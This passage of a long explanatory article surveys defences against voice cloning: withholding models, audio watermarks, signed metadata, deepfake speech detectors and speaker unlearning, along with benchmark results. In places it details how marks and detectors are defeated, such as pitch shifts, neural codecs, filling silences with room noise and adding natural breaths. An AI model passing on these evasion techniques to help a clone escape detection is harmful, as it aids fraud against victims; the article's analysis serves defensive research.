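That second condition did not hold for Voicebox. ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning when Meta made its announcement, and PlayHT began selling PlayHT 2.0 later the same year, so fraudsters had little reason to wait for Meta's model. Withholding it may well have kept Meta's software out of a scandal without preventing the fraud.

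Withholding a model also has disadvantages for people with legitimate uses. A patient who runs a model at home doesn't have to send recordings to a company or worry about losing the cloned voice if the company closes. Researchers who can run one themselves can generate as many examples as they need to test detectors. OpenAI's partners could help a few patients, but a model limited to a few organisations will reach only the people they serve.

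Open models weaken the checks on hosted services because they can generate the consent recordings that those checks require. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to The Register that open-source software complicates matters, but argued that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. She seems right, because finding, installing and running a model takes more skill and patience than uploading a clip to a website, and some people who would misuse the website won't take the trouble. It is unknown how many people this deters, and the number will shrink as downloadable models become easier to use.

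Brookman says that scammers mostly use commercial tools instead of creating their own, which would make checks on hosted services more valuable. But the known cases may be unrepresentative. Investigators could trace the Biden robocall partly because the company that made the tool kept customer records. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such records, so these cases are less likely to be identified.

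## Watermarks in generated speech

A service can watermark the audio it produces even when an impostor has passed its consent check. The watermark doesn't prevent cloning, but a journalist or investigator can later look for it in a voicemail or a clip on a news site, and sometimes use it to trace the account that made the recording.

A watermark should be inaudible, and it has to survive compression, editing and phone lines. Software must also detect it reliably in marked speech and almost never report one in real speech. The first two aims conflict. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that compression software discards the details people can't hear, which is where watermarks tend to be placed.

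False alarms matter because most audio is real. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical platform that checks a billion clips a day. If the detector wrongly flags one unmarked clip in 1,000, staff have about a million false alarms to review every day.

### How AudioSeal adds and finds a mark

San Roman and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed AudioSeal, the best-documented watermark for generated speech. It consists of two neural networks. The generator takes finished speech, *s*, and produces a faint sound of the same length, δ. Adding the two gives the marked speech:

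*s*_w = *s* + δ

The speech has about 400 times the power of the mark. Because the generator works on finished audio, a company can use it with any text-to-speech model. The second network, the detector, scores each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to carry the mark.

San Roman and colleagues trained the two networks together on one-second clips, in four steps:

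1. The generator adds a mark to the clip.
2. The software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second each. It usually replaces a stretch with the unmarked original, silence or part of another recording, but leaves one in five alone. This teaches the detector where a mark starts and stops.
3. The software applies a simulated edit, such as a filter, an echo, added noise or slower playback. It picks the edits that the detector handles worst more often.
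4. The detector scores every sample, and the software adjusts both networks to reduce the errors.

Training also penalises audible marks. People can't hear a faint sound when a louder one occupies the same frequencies at the same time, so the penalty depends on how loud the mark is compared with the speech in each frequency band. Listeners rated the quality of marked speech at 77 out of 100 on average and the originals at 80, a difference within the margin of error.

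To check a whole clip, the software averages the detector's scores and flags the clip if the average is above 0.5. This default would miss a small edit. If only one 0.4-second word in a ten-second recording carries a mark, the average is about 0.04. An investigator who suspects such an edit has to look at the scores moment by moment, and they are precise enough for this. When San Roman and colleagues marked one second of a ten-second recording, the overlap between the stretch AudioSeal identified and the real one scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for WavMark, an earlier watermark.

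### A message of sixteen bits

AudioSeal can also carry a message of 16 bits, which a company could use to identify the model or customer behind a clip. Sixteen bits allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different messages, so a random string of bits will match any given message once in 65,536 tries. The risk of a chance match grows with the number of messages that the company searches, and grows faster if it accepts a match with one wrong bit. For messages chosen at random, the chances are:

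| Messages searched | Exact match by chance | Match with at most one wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% | 0.026% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 93% |

AudioSeal reduces this problem by first checking whether a clip has a mark, and reading the message only if it does. But editing can still change some of the bits in a genuine mark. With 10,000 messages in use, a single changed bit turns one customer's message into another's about 15% of the time.

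San Roman and colleagues tested how well AudioSeal traces clips to their source, using 100,000 marked clips edited in various ways. With 10,000 possible messages, AudioSeal identified the wrong source for 11.84% of the clips in which it detected a mark. It detected the mark and identified the right source for 56.4% of all clips, so it must have missed the mark in roughly a third of them. Before closing an account on this evidence, a company should check its own records to see whether that customer generated the clip.

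### SynthID, PerTh and marks made during generation

Google's SynthID also hides an inaudible pattern in the sound. ElevenLabs adopted it in June 2026. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher explains that each file gets its own pattern. Fletcher reports that the mark survives compression, trimming and speed changes and did well in the company's benchmarks, but gives no detection rates.

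Resemble AI's watermark PerTh, short for "perceptual threshold", relies on louder sounds hiding quieter ones, as AudioSeal does. The company has published the software, and its downloadable cloning model, Chatterbox, adds a PerTh mark to the speech it generates. A developer who runs Chatterbox can leave that step out.

A watermark is harder to leave out when it is built into the model, for example by training the vocoder to produce marked sound. But O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* that such marks behave much like those added after the speech is generated. Training keeps the vocoder's output close to the unmarked speech, so the mark can't affect pitch, pronunciation or timing and remains a faint disturbance.

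Token-based models also allow a watermark to be added during generation, because the software has to choose each token from several plausible ones. In a simple version, a secret key labels half of all tokens as favoured, and the software chooses those slightly more often. Suppose that 60% of the tokens in marked speech are favoured. At 25 tokens per second, a ten-second clip would contain 150 favoured tokens out of 250. Chance would produce at least that many in only about one unmarked clip in 1,000. A three-second clip gives much weaker evidence, because chance would produce at least the same proportion about once in 20. The detector also has to turn the sound back into tokens, and it won't always recover the original ones.

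*Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (2025) describes a more refined mark of this kind, which doesn't change how often the model uses each token overall. Its developers tested it with thirteen kinds of processing and found it more robust than similar marks. *NeuMark-Native* (2026) adds a mark to a token-based speech model without retraining the model itself. Someone who downloads such a model might find the mark harder to remove than one added in a separate final step, but could choose an unmarked model instead.

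### What removes a mark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AudioMarkBench*, ran the first systematic test of how well audio watermarks resist removal and forgery. They used three watermarks, AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre, to mark 20,000 clips from Common Voice, in 25 languages, and 20,000 from LibriSpeech. They then applied twelve common kinds of processing and tried three deliberate attacks on smaller samples. All three detectors had error rates below 1% on untouched audio. The marks held up well against filters, echo and changes of speed, but some compression methods removed them without ruining the sound, including Opus, which many internet calls use. AudioSeal was the most robust and WavMark the least. Added noise removed marks from women's voices more often than from men's.

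O'Reilly and colleagues tested five watermarks on 200 five-second clips of clean speech. The table shows how often the detector found the mark with its threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of unmarked clips.

| Processing | AudioSeal | Timbre | WavMark | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Opus compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
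| Changed speed | 15% | 27% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Changed pitch | 4% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 71% |
| Four neural speech codecs | 0–1% | 1–6% | 0% | 3–7% | 2–44% |
| Neural denoising | 2–4% | 0–4% | 0% | 1–3% | 0–1% |

MaskMark comes from O'Reilly's own group, and Collaborative is a watermark trained into a vocoder. The neural codecs in the table work much like the one in VALL-E. Their compact code keeps the words and the voice but has little room for a faint watermark. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that these codecs and denoisers cut detection to near zero for every watermark. This slightly overstates the effect of the codecs, because detectors still found the Collaborative watermark about 40% of the time with three of the four codecs.

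The two studies report different results for Opus, probably in part because they set the detectors' thresholds differently. Liu and colleagues used one threshold, chosen on clean audio, throughout. O'Reilly and colleagues chose a new one for each kind of processing, so a weakened mark still counted as found if it scored above unmarked speech that had been through the same process. In everyday use, the processing a clip has been through is unknown, so the fixed threshold is closer to practice.

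Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine watermarks with 22 kinds of processing in 109 settings, and none survived all of them. Changing the pitch defeated all nine while keeping the sound quality good. Software then recovered fewer than 60% of the hidden bits, when guessing would give 50%. They also played marked audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. A few watermarks survived at half a metre but none at five metres, though this test used only five clips per watermark.

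Passing marked speech through a voice conversion model, or using it as the reference sample for a zero-shot clone, also reduced watermark recovery to about the level of guessing. A clone made from marked cloned speech therefore doesn't carry the original watermark.

A claim that a watermark "survives cropping" means little without details of the test, because results for the same watermark can vary a lot. Wen and colleagues recovered over 80% of WavMark's bits after cutting clips, but *CRAW* (2026) reports a detection score of only 0.01 to 0.05 out of 1 for WavMark after cropping. WavMark has to search for the start of its message, and the two tests may have handled that search differently. In the *CRAW* test, AudioSeal scored 0.995 when the middle or end of a clip was missing and 0.10 when the beginning was missing.

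*The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement* (2026) compares several types of software for cleaning up noisy speech. Those that use a language model to regenerate the speech were the most effective at removing watermarks. Someone could therefore remove a watermark by accident while trying to make a bad recording easier to hear.

Some developers are designing marks to survive this kind of regeneration. *NeuMark* (2026) places the mark in the compact code that a neural codec uses, so that the codec is more likely to preserve it. *SSTMark* (2026) uses speech-to-text and text-to-speech software to mark speech at the level of meaning rather than in fine acoustic detail. Both report better robustness in their developers' own tests, but independent tests are often less favourable.

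The three independent studies from 2024 and 2025 leave two gaps that matter for voice fraud. None sent marked speech through an actual phone call, which can combine a narrow frequency range, compression and background noise, and none tested SynthID or PerTh. ElevenLabs says its mark is hidden in frequencies that other sounds mask, which suggests it could share some weaknesses with the marks in the table, but nobody outside the companies has published figures to settle this.

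### Marks on real speech

A forged mark makes a genuine recording look synthetic. Fraudsters have little use for this, but a politician might use it to disown a damaging recording. Liu and colleagues found forgery much harder than removal. Ordinary processing almost never produced a false mark, and attackers who could only query the detector had to damage the sound badly to create one. Attackers with full access to the detector's parameters, however, could forge all the marks and keep good sound quality.

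San Roman and colleagues advise companies to keep the detector's parameters secret. The AudioSeal models that Liu and colleagues tested are public, so a company that wants a secret detector has to train its own pair of networks. PerTh has a more basic problem, because anyone with the published software can add its mark to any recording.

Fletcher states that nobody can copy SynthID's mark onto audio that ElevenLabs didn't generate, but doesn't describe a test of this claim. Even a genuine mark doesn't prove that the speaker never said the words. Google's detector reports whether AI created or edited a file, so someone who uses a marking tool to improve a recording of a real interview could add a mark to real speech.

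Keeping a detector secret also makes it less useful to the public. In Liu and colleagues' tests, attackers who could query a detector thousands of times removed the WavMark and Timbre marks with little loss of quality, but the attack failed against AudioSeal's standard detector. A company can limit how many checks each user can run, which would hinder such an attack without affecting someone who wants to check one voicemail.

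### Signed metadata

Companies can attach a signed record to the file instead of hiding a signal in the sound. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that creates the audio writes down which tool made it and computes a short digital fingerprint of the file. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with a public key. If someone has altered the audio or the record, the check fails.

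A signature is much harder to forge than a watermark and almost never matches by chance, but it is easy to lose. Wen and colleagues note that people can strip metadata from a file, and that ordinary processing can remove it too. If a fraudster plays a signed clip to a grandparent over the phone, the signature is lost because the phone network transmits the sound, not the file.

ElevenLabs uses C2PA records as well as watermarks. If a file loses its C2PA record, a watermark can help by pointing to a stored copy. Fletcher hopes that SynthID will make it possible to reattach lost records this way, which would work only if the watermark itself survived.

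### Who can check a clone

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), it checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. The list doesn't specify which of the companies' products add marks, so some of their generated speech may be unmarked.

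ElevenLabs isn't on the list. Its help page *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says Google's tools can't yet read the SynthID marks in ElevenLabs audio, and ElevenLabs says its own detector can't read marks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI. Audio from Google and ElevenLabs therefore needs separate detectors, even though both companies use SynthID.

| Source of the speech | Mark | Who can check it |
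|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | SynthID, from June 2026 | anyone signed in to ElevenLabs |
| Google | SynthID | anyone, through Google's public detector |
| OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao | SynthID, on output they have marked | anyone, through Google's public detector |
| Chatterbox | PerTh, unless the developer leaves it out | anyone who runs the published software |

ElevenLabs began watermarking speech made by free users and some paid features, and planned to cover its other customers and products during July 2026, according to its page *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*. Nothing it generated before June 2026 has a watermark, so the fake Biden message doesn't have one. Other companies' models used through ElevenLabs generally don't add one either, according to its *Audio detector* page. If ElevenLabs' detector finds no watermark, it uses a classifier, which can be wrong about unmarked speech.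 A positive result may therefore come from the classifier and not from a watermark.

Someone with a suspicious voicemail may have to try several detectors, and failing to find a watermark is only weak evidence that the clip is real. A fake could come from a model that adds no watermark, or could have lost its watermark after it was generated. Suppose an investigator thinks a clip is as likely to be fake as real, and the available detectors would find a watermark in 30% of fakes. If they find none, the chance that the clip is fake falls only from 50% to about 41%.

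Wider use of watermarks, which some laws now require, would make the absence of one more informative. But Wen and colleagues point out that every model would need to add one, and nobody can add watermarking to the copies of unmarked open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Fraudsters can choose those models, so a missing watermark is least informative when a recording may be fraudulent.

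## Detecting synthetic speech without a watermark

When Meta withheld Voicebox, it offered a classifier as its main protection against misuse. Such a classifier detects traces that speech software leaves by accident, so it can work without a watermark. Le and colleagues trained theirs, a small neural network, on spectrograms of real audiobook recordings and of copies in which Voicebox had regenerated 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech sounds. It scores a short stretch of a clip every quarter of a second and averages the scores.

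The classifier distinguished original recordings from Voicebox's output with 100% accuracy. Le and colleagues then made the test harder by converting the original recordings into spectrograms and putting them through the same vocoder as Voicebox's output.

| Share of the clip that Voicebox generated | Accuracy against original recordings | Accuracy against vocoded real speech | Generated clips missed in the second test |
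|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 90.7% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 80.9% | 16.9% |
| 30% | 100% | 70.4% | 32.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The perfect score therefore came largely from the vocoder's traces rather than from anything Voicebox did to the voice. Le and colleagues reach the same conclusion, because a classifier could separate original recordings from vocoded real ones just as easily. A forger might remove this clue by using a different vocoder, and a real recording that had been through a vocoder might be mistaken for a fake. King adds that people with Voicebox's code could have changed it enough to evade the classifier.

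Le and colleagues attribute the weaker results on lightly edited clips to averaging the scores, which can hide a short edit, as it can with AudioSeal. Using the highest score instead would catch more of these edits but would also flag more real clips. A ten-second clip has about 40 scores, and if each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the software would wrongly flag about a third of real clips that long.

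Even the 100% result for lightly edited clips may not hold for real forgeries. The vocoder presumably rebuilt each entire test clip, whereas a forger can paste one new word into the original recording and leave the rest untouched.

### What a detector learns from its examples

According to King, every current detector turns a recording into a set of measurements and then classifies them. Many developers start with a model such as WavLM, already trained on a lot of real speech. They add a classifier and train both on recordings labelled real or generated. The detector then gives each new recording a score, and whoever runs it picks the threshold at which a score counts as fake. Developers often add noise, echo and compression to the training clips so that the detector doesn't depend on details that a phone line would erase.

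Detectors learn for themselves which differences separate real recordings from fake ones, and some of these differences have little to do with speech. In the data for two earlier rounds of ASVspoof, a series of public detection contests, real recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones, so a detector could score well by measuring the silence. King describes two simple ways to fool detectors that rely on such cues: adding noise to the whole clip, and replacing perfectly silent gaps with the recorded hum of an empty room.

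Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, examined three detectors that use WavLM and have similar error rates. For each of 100 recordings, they calculated how much each moment pushed the score towards "fake", compared with average real speech, then listened to the moments that mattered most. One detector, AASIST, reacted mainly to background sound and unnaturally clean silence. Another reacted to brief faults in individual sounds, such as a distorted "s", and the third to word endings that lacked a natural echo. All three tended to treat a natural breath as a sign of a real speaker, so convincing breaths can help a clone pass as real.

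To check the finding about silence, Staněk and colleagues made the pauses in the fakes look almost like average real pauses to each detector. At the same threshold, the share of fakes that AASIST accepted as real rose from 4% to 99.99%. Results for the detector that relied on individual speech sounds hardly changed.

### The equal error rate and the threshold problem

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it flags. Guessing gives 50%, and a detector with a higher rate is wrong more often than it is right at that threshold.

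To find that threshold, researchers need to know which test clips are fake, and a bank screening calls doesn't have that information. In the silence experiment, AASIST's equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1% because the detector still ranked most fakes as more suspicious than most real clips. But all the scores had shifted, which made the detector useless at its old threshold.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest ASVspoof contest, in which the best entry had the same problem. The winning system had an equal error rate of 2.59% when teams could use outside data and pre-trained models. The organisers also tested each system at a threshold fixed in advance, about −0.64, with higher scores meaning "real". The winner's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so at that threshold it would have accepted every fake. Converting the scores to the expected scale largely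 fixes this, but a buyer who saw only the 2.59% wouldn't know to do it.

### Generators missing from the training data

Developers train a detector on the fakes available at the time, but a fraudster can use a newer model. The ASVspoof 5 contest was designed to test how well detectors handle unfamiliar fakes. Its training, development and test sets used different speakers and attack methods, and the organisers trimmed the silences at both ends of the test clips. Two detectors that had done well in earlier contests had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best system trained only on the contest's data had a rate of 8.61%.

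But all of the contest's real speech came from audiobooks. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested four of the top five systems on clips from other collections in a second paper called *ASVspoof 5*. Each set had 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips.

| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
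| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed media | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild, public figures in online audio | 6.9–14.7% |

Most of these fakes are older than the ones the systems were trained on, and many are cruder. Detectors evidently fail on unfamiliar speech, whether or not it is more realistic. For systems trained only on the contest data, the hardest fakes to detect in ASVspoof 5 came from MaryTTS, which joins fragments of recorded speech much as the first Siri voices did. Systems that used pre-trained models detected MaryTTS speech well and did worst on YourTTS, a zero-shot cloning model.

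King cites research in which some detectors failed even on generators they had been trained to detect, after almost trivial changes to those generators, such as retraining them on different data or changing the initial random seed. King thinks an undergraduate computer scientist could make such changes.

Detectors do much worse on fakes from the internet than on earlier tests. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports that six detectors all had an AUC above 0.978 on a sample of ASVspoof 2019. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real clip, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Deepfake-Eval-2024 contains fakes that people posted on social media or submitted for checking in 2024. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), leading audio detectors had about half the AUC on this collection that they had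 on earlier tests. Halving a nearly perfect AUC would make a detector about as accurate as guessing.

For *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight published models, without retraining them, on speech from ten generators released or updated between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the models were built as detectors, and the eighth was a speaker verification model adapted for detection. The lowest equal error rate was 29.0%, and four models had rates of 47% or higher. On speech from Seed-VC, a voice conversion system, no model had a rate below 41%.

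More varied training data helps. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data and tested each version on 14 collections. The best version had an average equal error rate of 11.0%, compared with 20.3% for the worst, but its rate still ranged from 1.6% to 25.9% across the collections. *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports beating earlier public systems across a 14-collection leaderboard, mainly through more varied training data rather than a new design. King suggests relying less on examples of fakes and learning more precisely what real speech is like, since real speech changes much more slowly than the software that imitates it.

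### Compression, noise and other languages

Compression can remove the traces that a detector uses. Saving the fakes as low-quality MP3 files raised the equal error rate of Sharma and Wang's best detector from 26.7% to 48.4%. Compression can also add traces. Staněk and colleagues found that all three of their detectors confidently labelled real recordings as fake after heavy compression with codecs used for phone and internet calls.

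Neural codecs make this worse because they rebuild speech much as a cloning model does. EnCodec, the codec in VALL-E, was the hardest form of compression for detectors in ASVspoof 5, followed by codecs that limit speech to the narrow frequency range of an old phone line. If phone and video services adopt neural codecs, as King expects they may, real callers' speech will carry the traces that many detectors now treat as signs of a fake. The Voicebox classifier's problem with vocoded speech would then become common.

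Adding white noise lowered the best detector's equal error rate in Sharma and Wang's test from 26.7% to 17.4%. They suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. A simpler explanation is that their collection contains noisy versions of the fakes but not of the real recordings, so the detector could have used the noise itself to identify the fakes. For the same reason, their MP3 result doesn't show how the detector would handle a mixture of real and fake speech when both are compressed.

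The ASVspoof contests have used only English. *AUDDT*, a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports that a widely used model was much less accurate in languages it had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues mention adding synthetic English in foreign accents to the training data as a partial remedy. Cloning models already speak many languages, so English-only tests are weak evidence of how well a detector would screen calls for a bank in Warsaw or São Paulo.

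### How commercial detectors compare

Companies that sell detectors usually quote results from tests that buyers can't inspect. Podonos, the evaluation firm that compared PlayAI's Dialog with ElevenLabs, now runs a public comparison of detectors. The firm gives every company the same 4,524 short English clips, half of them real, without saying which ones. The fakes come from about 25 systems, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox.

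Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, analyse the October 2026 results for 28 systems. Their own company's two ARCAS models came first, with three errors each. Most of the free academic detectors did little better than guessing, and Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* notes that one of them labelled every clip fake. A downloadable model from Pella Research was right 95.8% of the time, so being free to download doesn't explain the poor results.

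These scores are far better than the academic ones, and the best systems do seem to recognise speech from many current generators. But the test favours them, partly because its real speech comes from three well-known public collections of people reading aloud, which developers commonly use as training examples of real speech. Companies also now run their own detectors, send in the answers, and see their results before deciding whether to publish them. The clips have none of the background noise or crosstalk of an ordinary call.

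Podonos has prepared versions of the same clips that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls, but had not published results for them by the end of October. Those results would be much more useful to a call centre than further improvement on clean audio.

### A million phone calls

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if clones are rare. Suppose a phone company screens 1,000,000 calls, of which 1,000 use a cloned voice. Its detector catches 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls. It raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are correct.

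An alarm is 95 times as likely for a clone (95%) as for a real voice (1%), so it multiplies the odds that the voice is synthetic by 95:

odds after the alarm = odds before × 95

For the phone company, an alarm raises the odds of a fake from 1:999 to 95:999, which is the same 9%. A journalist who thinks a leaked clip is as likely to be fake as real starts at 1:1, and an alarm from the same detector raises those odds to 95:1, or 99%.

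The next table applies some of the Podonos error rates to the million calls. It generously assumes that the detectors would do as well on the phone as on clean clips.

| Detector | Real speech flagged | Fakes missed | Clones caught | Real callers flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCAS | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% | 996 | 6,993 | 12% |
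| Hiya | 0.5% | 1.2% | 988 | 4,995 | 17% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 963 | 61,938 | 1.5% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 695 | 23,976 | 2.8% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 964 | 536,463 | 0.2% |

Even a detector that made three mistakes in 4,524 clips would be wrong in half of its alarms. Hiya and Reality Defender refused to judge some clips, so their rates cover only the clips they judged. All the companies could change their thresholds. Reality Defender would flag far fewer real callers at a stricter setting but would miss more clones, and the published figures don't show how many more.

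Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If it only asks the customer for a second proof of identity, 9,990 real customers lose a minute each and the bank has a chance to stop 950 impostors. If it freezes every flagged account, the detector may do more harm than the fraud. Wang and colleagues made a similar judgement when they set the rules for ASVspoof 5. They assumed that 5% of speech is fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real speaker. Because real speech is so much more common, a one-point rise in the share of real speech rejected still counts nearly twice as much as a one-point rise in the share of fakes accepted.

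### Detectors on live calls and in newsrooms

Banks, call centres, phone companies and online platforms already buy detection as a service, according to Selvarajan and colleagues. On a live call, the detector has to identify synthetic speech before the caller gets what they want. Most of the commercial systems in the Podonos comparison process speech faster than people speak, so computing time rarely prevents this.

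A clip or call may contain too little synthetic speech for a detector to work well. Modulate says on its *deepfake detection* page that its detector gives its first verdict after 2.5 seconds of speech, and Reality Defender's refused every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds. In the fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter, the daughter's supposed voice spoke for only a few seconds before a man took over. If that voice was a clone, a detector that averaged its scores over the whole call would have been scoring mostly real speech, as the Voicebox classifier was with lightly edited clips. A detector that gives a new verdict several times a second, as Modulate's does, has a better chance of catching the clone but also many more opportunities to raise a false alarm.

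Many family emergency scam calls do not go through a bank or call centre. A detector would have to run on the victim's phone or in the phone company's network, and the victim would have to act on a warning that, at the rates above, is usually wrong. Ringing the relative back is an easier and more reliable check.

Journalists have more time and usually a better reason for suspicion, but they work with harder material, such as leaked phone calls and clips that people have saved and reposted many times. Detectors did much worse on In-the-Wild and Deepfake-Eval-2024, which are closer to this material than the Podonos clips are. The 99% in the journalist's example holds only if the detector has a 1% false alarm rate on such recordings.

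### When a real recording is called fake

King writes that every detector will label some real speech as fake. Heavy compression makes this mistake more likely, so a bank customer with a poor connection may be wrongly flagged on call after call, whereas a random mistake probably wouldn't recur the next day. The bank could easily take the repeated warnings as confirmation that the voice is fake.

Running a recording through several detectors adds less than it seems to. Staněk and colleagues found that their three detectors used different clues on most clips, but made the same mistake on heavily compressed ones. Combining all three lowered the equal error rate only to 3.77%, from 3.98% for the best detector alone. If three tools give a journalist the same verdict on a recording from a bad phone line, they may all be making the same mistake.

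Wrongly labelling a real news recording as fake can do lasting damage. Suppose someone secretly records a politician offering a bribe, and the clip reaches a newsroom as a compressed voice message. If a detector labels it fake, the newsroom may drop a true story, and the politician can cite the result for years. The person who made the recording may also be accused of forgery. Cleaning up the sound first could make this error more likely, since Wang and colleagues warn that neural noise reduction can leave traces like those of generated speech. A newsroom should test the earliest copy it can get and weigh the score alongside other evidence, such as who made the recording and whether anyone else was in the room.

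A detector can also correctly identify synthetic speech and still lead to a false accusation. For example, a person with motor neurone disease might phone their bank using a clone of their own voice. A more accurate detector would flag this genuine customer more reliably. The bank needs another way to recognise them, such as a note on the account and a second proof of identity, because nothing in the sound distinguishes their clone from one made by a thief.

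## Making one person's voice harder to clone

Watermarks and detectors are useful only after a clone exists. An impostor won't ask for consent, so a person who doesn't want to be cloned may never get the chance to refuse. Some services keep block lists, but mostly of famous voices. Researchers have also tried changing a cloning model so that it can't copy a particular person, and changing the person's recordings so that models copy the voice badly.

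### Why deleting someone's recordings isn't enough

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained their own copy of Voicebox on 50,000 hours of audiobooks recorded by about 7,000 readers. They then picked ten of the readers at random and treated them as people who had asked not to be cloned.

Retraining the model from scratch without the ten readers' recordings, the obvious response to such a request, did little to prevent cloning because a zero-shot model can copy voices it was not trained on. When Kim and colleagues did this, the speaker similarity (SIM) between the ten readers' samples and their clones fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. On the same scale, two real recordings of one person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of two different people scored 0.09.

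Kim and colleagues also tried running the training in reverse, so that the model got worse at reproducing the ten readers' speech. This damaged its speech for all speakers. With a related method, the model got 47% of the words wrong when given a sample from one of the ten.

### Training a model to use a different voice

Speaker identity unlearning, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, is further training that makes a model respond to a listed person's sample with someone else's voice. The difficulty is finding examples to train on, since no recording exists of a random stranger reading the right words with the right timing. Kim and colleagues get the original model to produce them:

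1. The software gives the original model a text but no reference sample, so the model speaks in whatever voice the random starting noise leads to.
2. The software gives a second copy of the model the same text along with a listed speaker's sample, and trains it to produce the random voice from step 1.
3. In about 80% of cases, the second copy trains on other speakers in the usual way, so that it can still clone them.

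The voice that the model produces for a listed speaker has to vary. If the model always raised the speaker's pitch by the same amount, for example, an impostor could lower it again.

The table compares this method with the alternatives. The unlisted speakers are readers from another collection, whom the model had never trained on.

| Model | SIM, listed | SIM, unlisted | WER, listed | WER, unlisted |
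|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Trained again without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Training run in reverse | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Unlearning, with other people's real recordings as targets | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Unlearning, with random generated voices as targets | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

A similarity of 0.169 is within the normal range for two different people. Twenty-five listeners also rated the listed speakers' clones for similarity on a scale of 1 to 5, giving them 4.44 before unlearning and 1.28 afterwards. The similarity score for unlisted speakers fell by less than 3%. The method also worked on a person who was not in the training data, lowering similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. This matters because most people who object to being cloned won't know whether a model trained on their voice.

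People who sound like a listed speaker could also lose the use of the model. Kim and colleagues checked this with samples from unlisted speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a listed speaker's voice. Similarity for these samples fell only from 0.637 to 0.622.

### Longer lists and other models

Results hardly changed as the list grew. Similarity for listed speakers was 0.164 with one name, 0.159 with three and 0.169 with ten, and the model copied unlisted speakers about equally well each time. But the ten-speaker figures seem to come from the main experiment, which used 145,000 training steps, while the shorter lists took 10,000, so a longer list may need more training. Ten names is also very few for a service with millions of users, and the results don't show what would happen with 10,000 names.

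The method did much worse when other researchers tried it on F5-TTS. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, adapted it using the original code and trained for 430 hours on two graphics processors. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.510 for listed speakers and from 0.678 to 0.549 for unlisted ones, so the model got worse at copying everyone, and only slightly more so for the people on the list. They were promoting a rival method and had less reason to get the best out of this one, but the good results on Voicebox still may not carry over to other models.

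Their own method leaves the model's parameters alone and intervenes while it is generating speech. At each stage, a model like F5-TTS represents the speech as a long list of numbers. The software averages these numbers over 30 other speakers and finds the direction, *s*, that leads from the average to the listed speaker. It then removes the part of the listed speaker's numbers, *h*, that lies in that direction:

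new *h* = *h* − 1.2 (*h* · *s*) *s*

Suppose the average is (0, 4) and the listed speaker's numbers are (3, 4). The direction is then (1, 0), and the formula changes the 3 to 3 − 3.6 = −0.6 and leaves the 4 unchanged. The software applies the formula only at the stages where the speaker differs most from the average.

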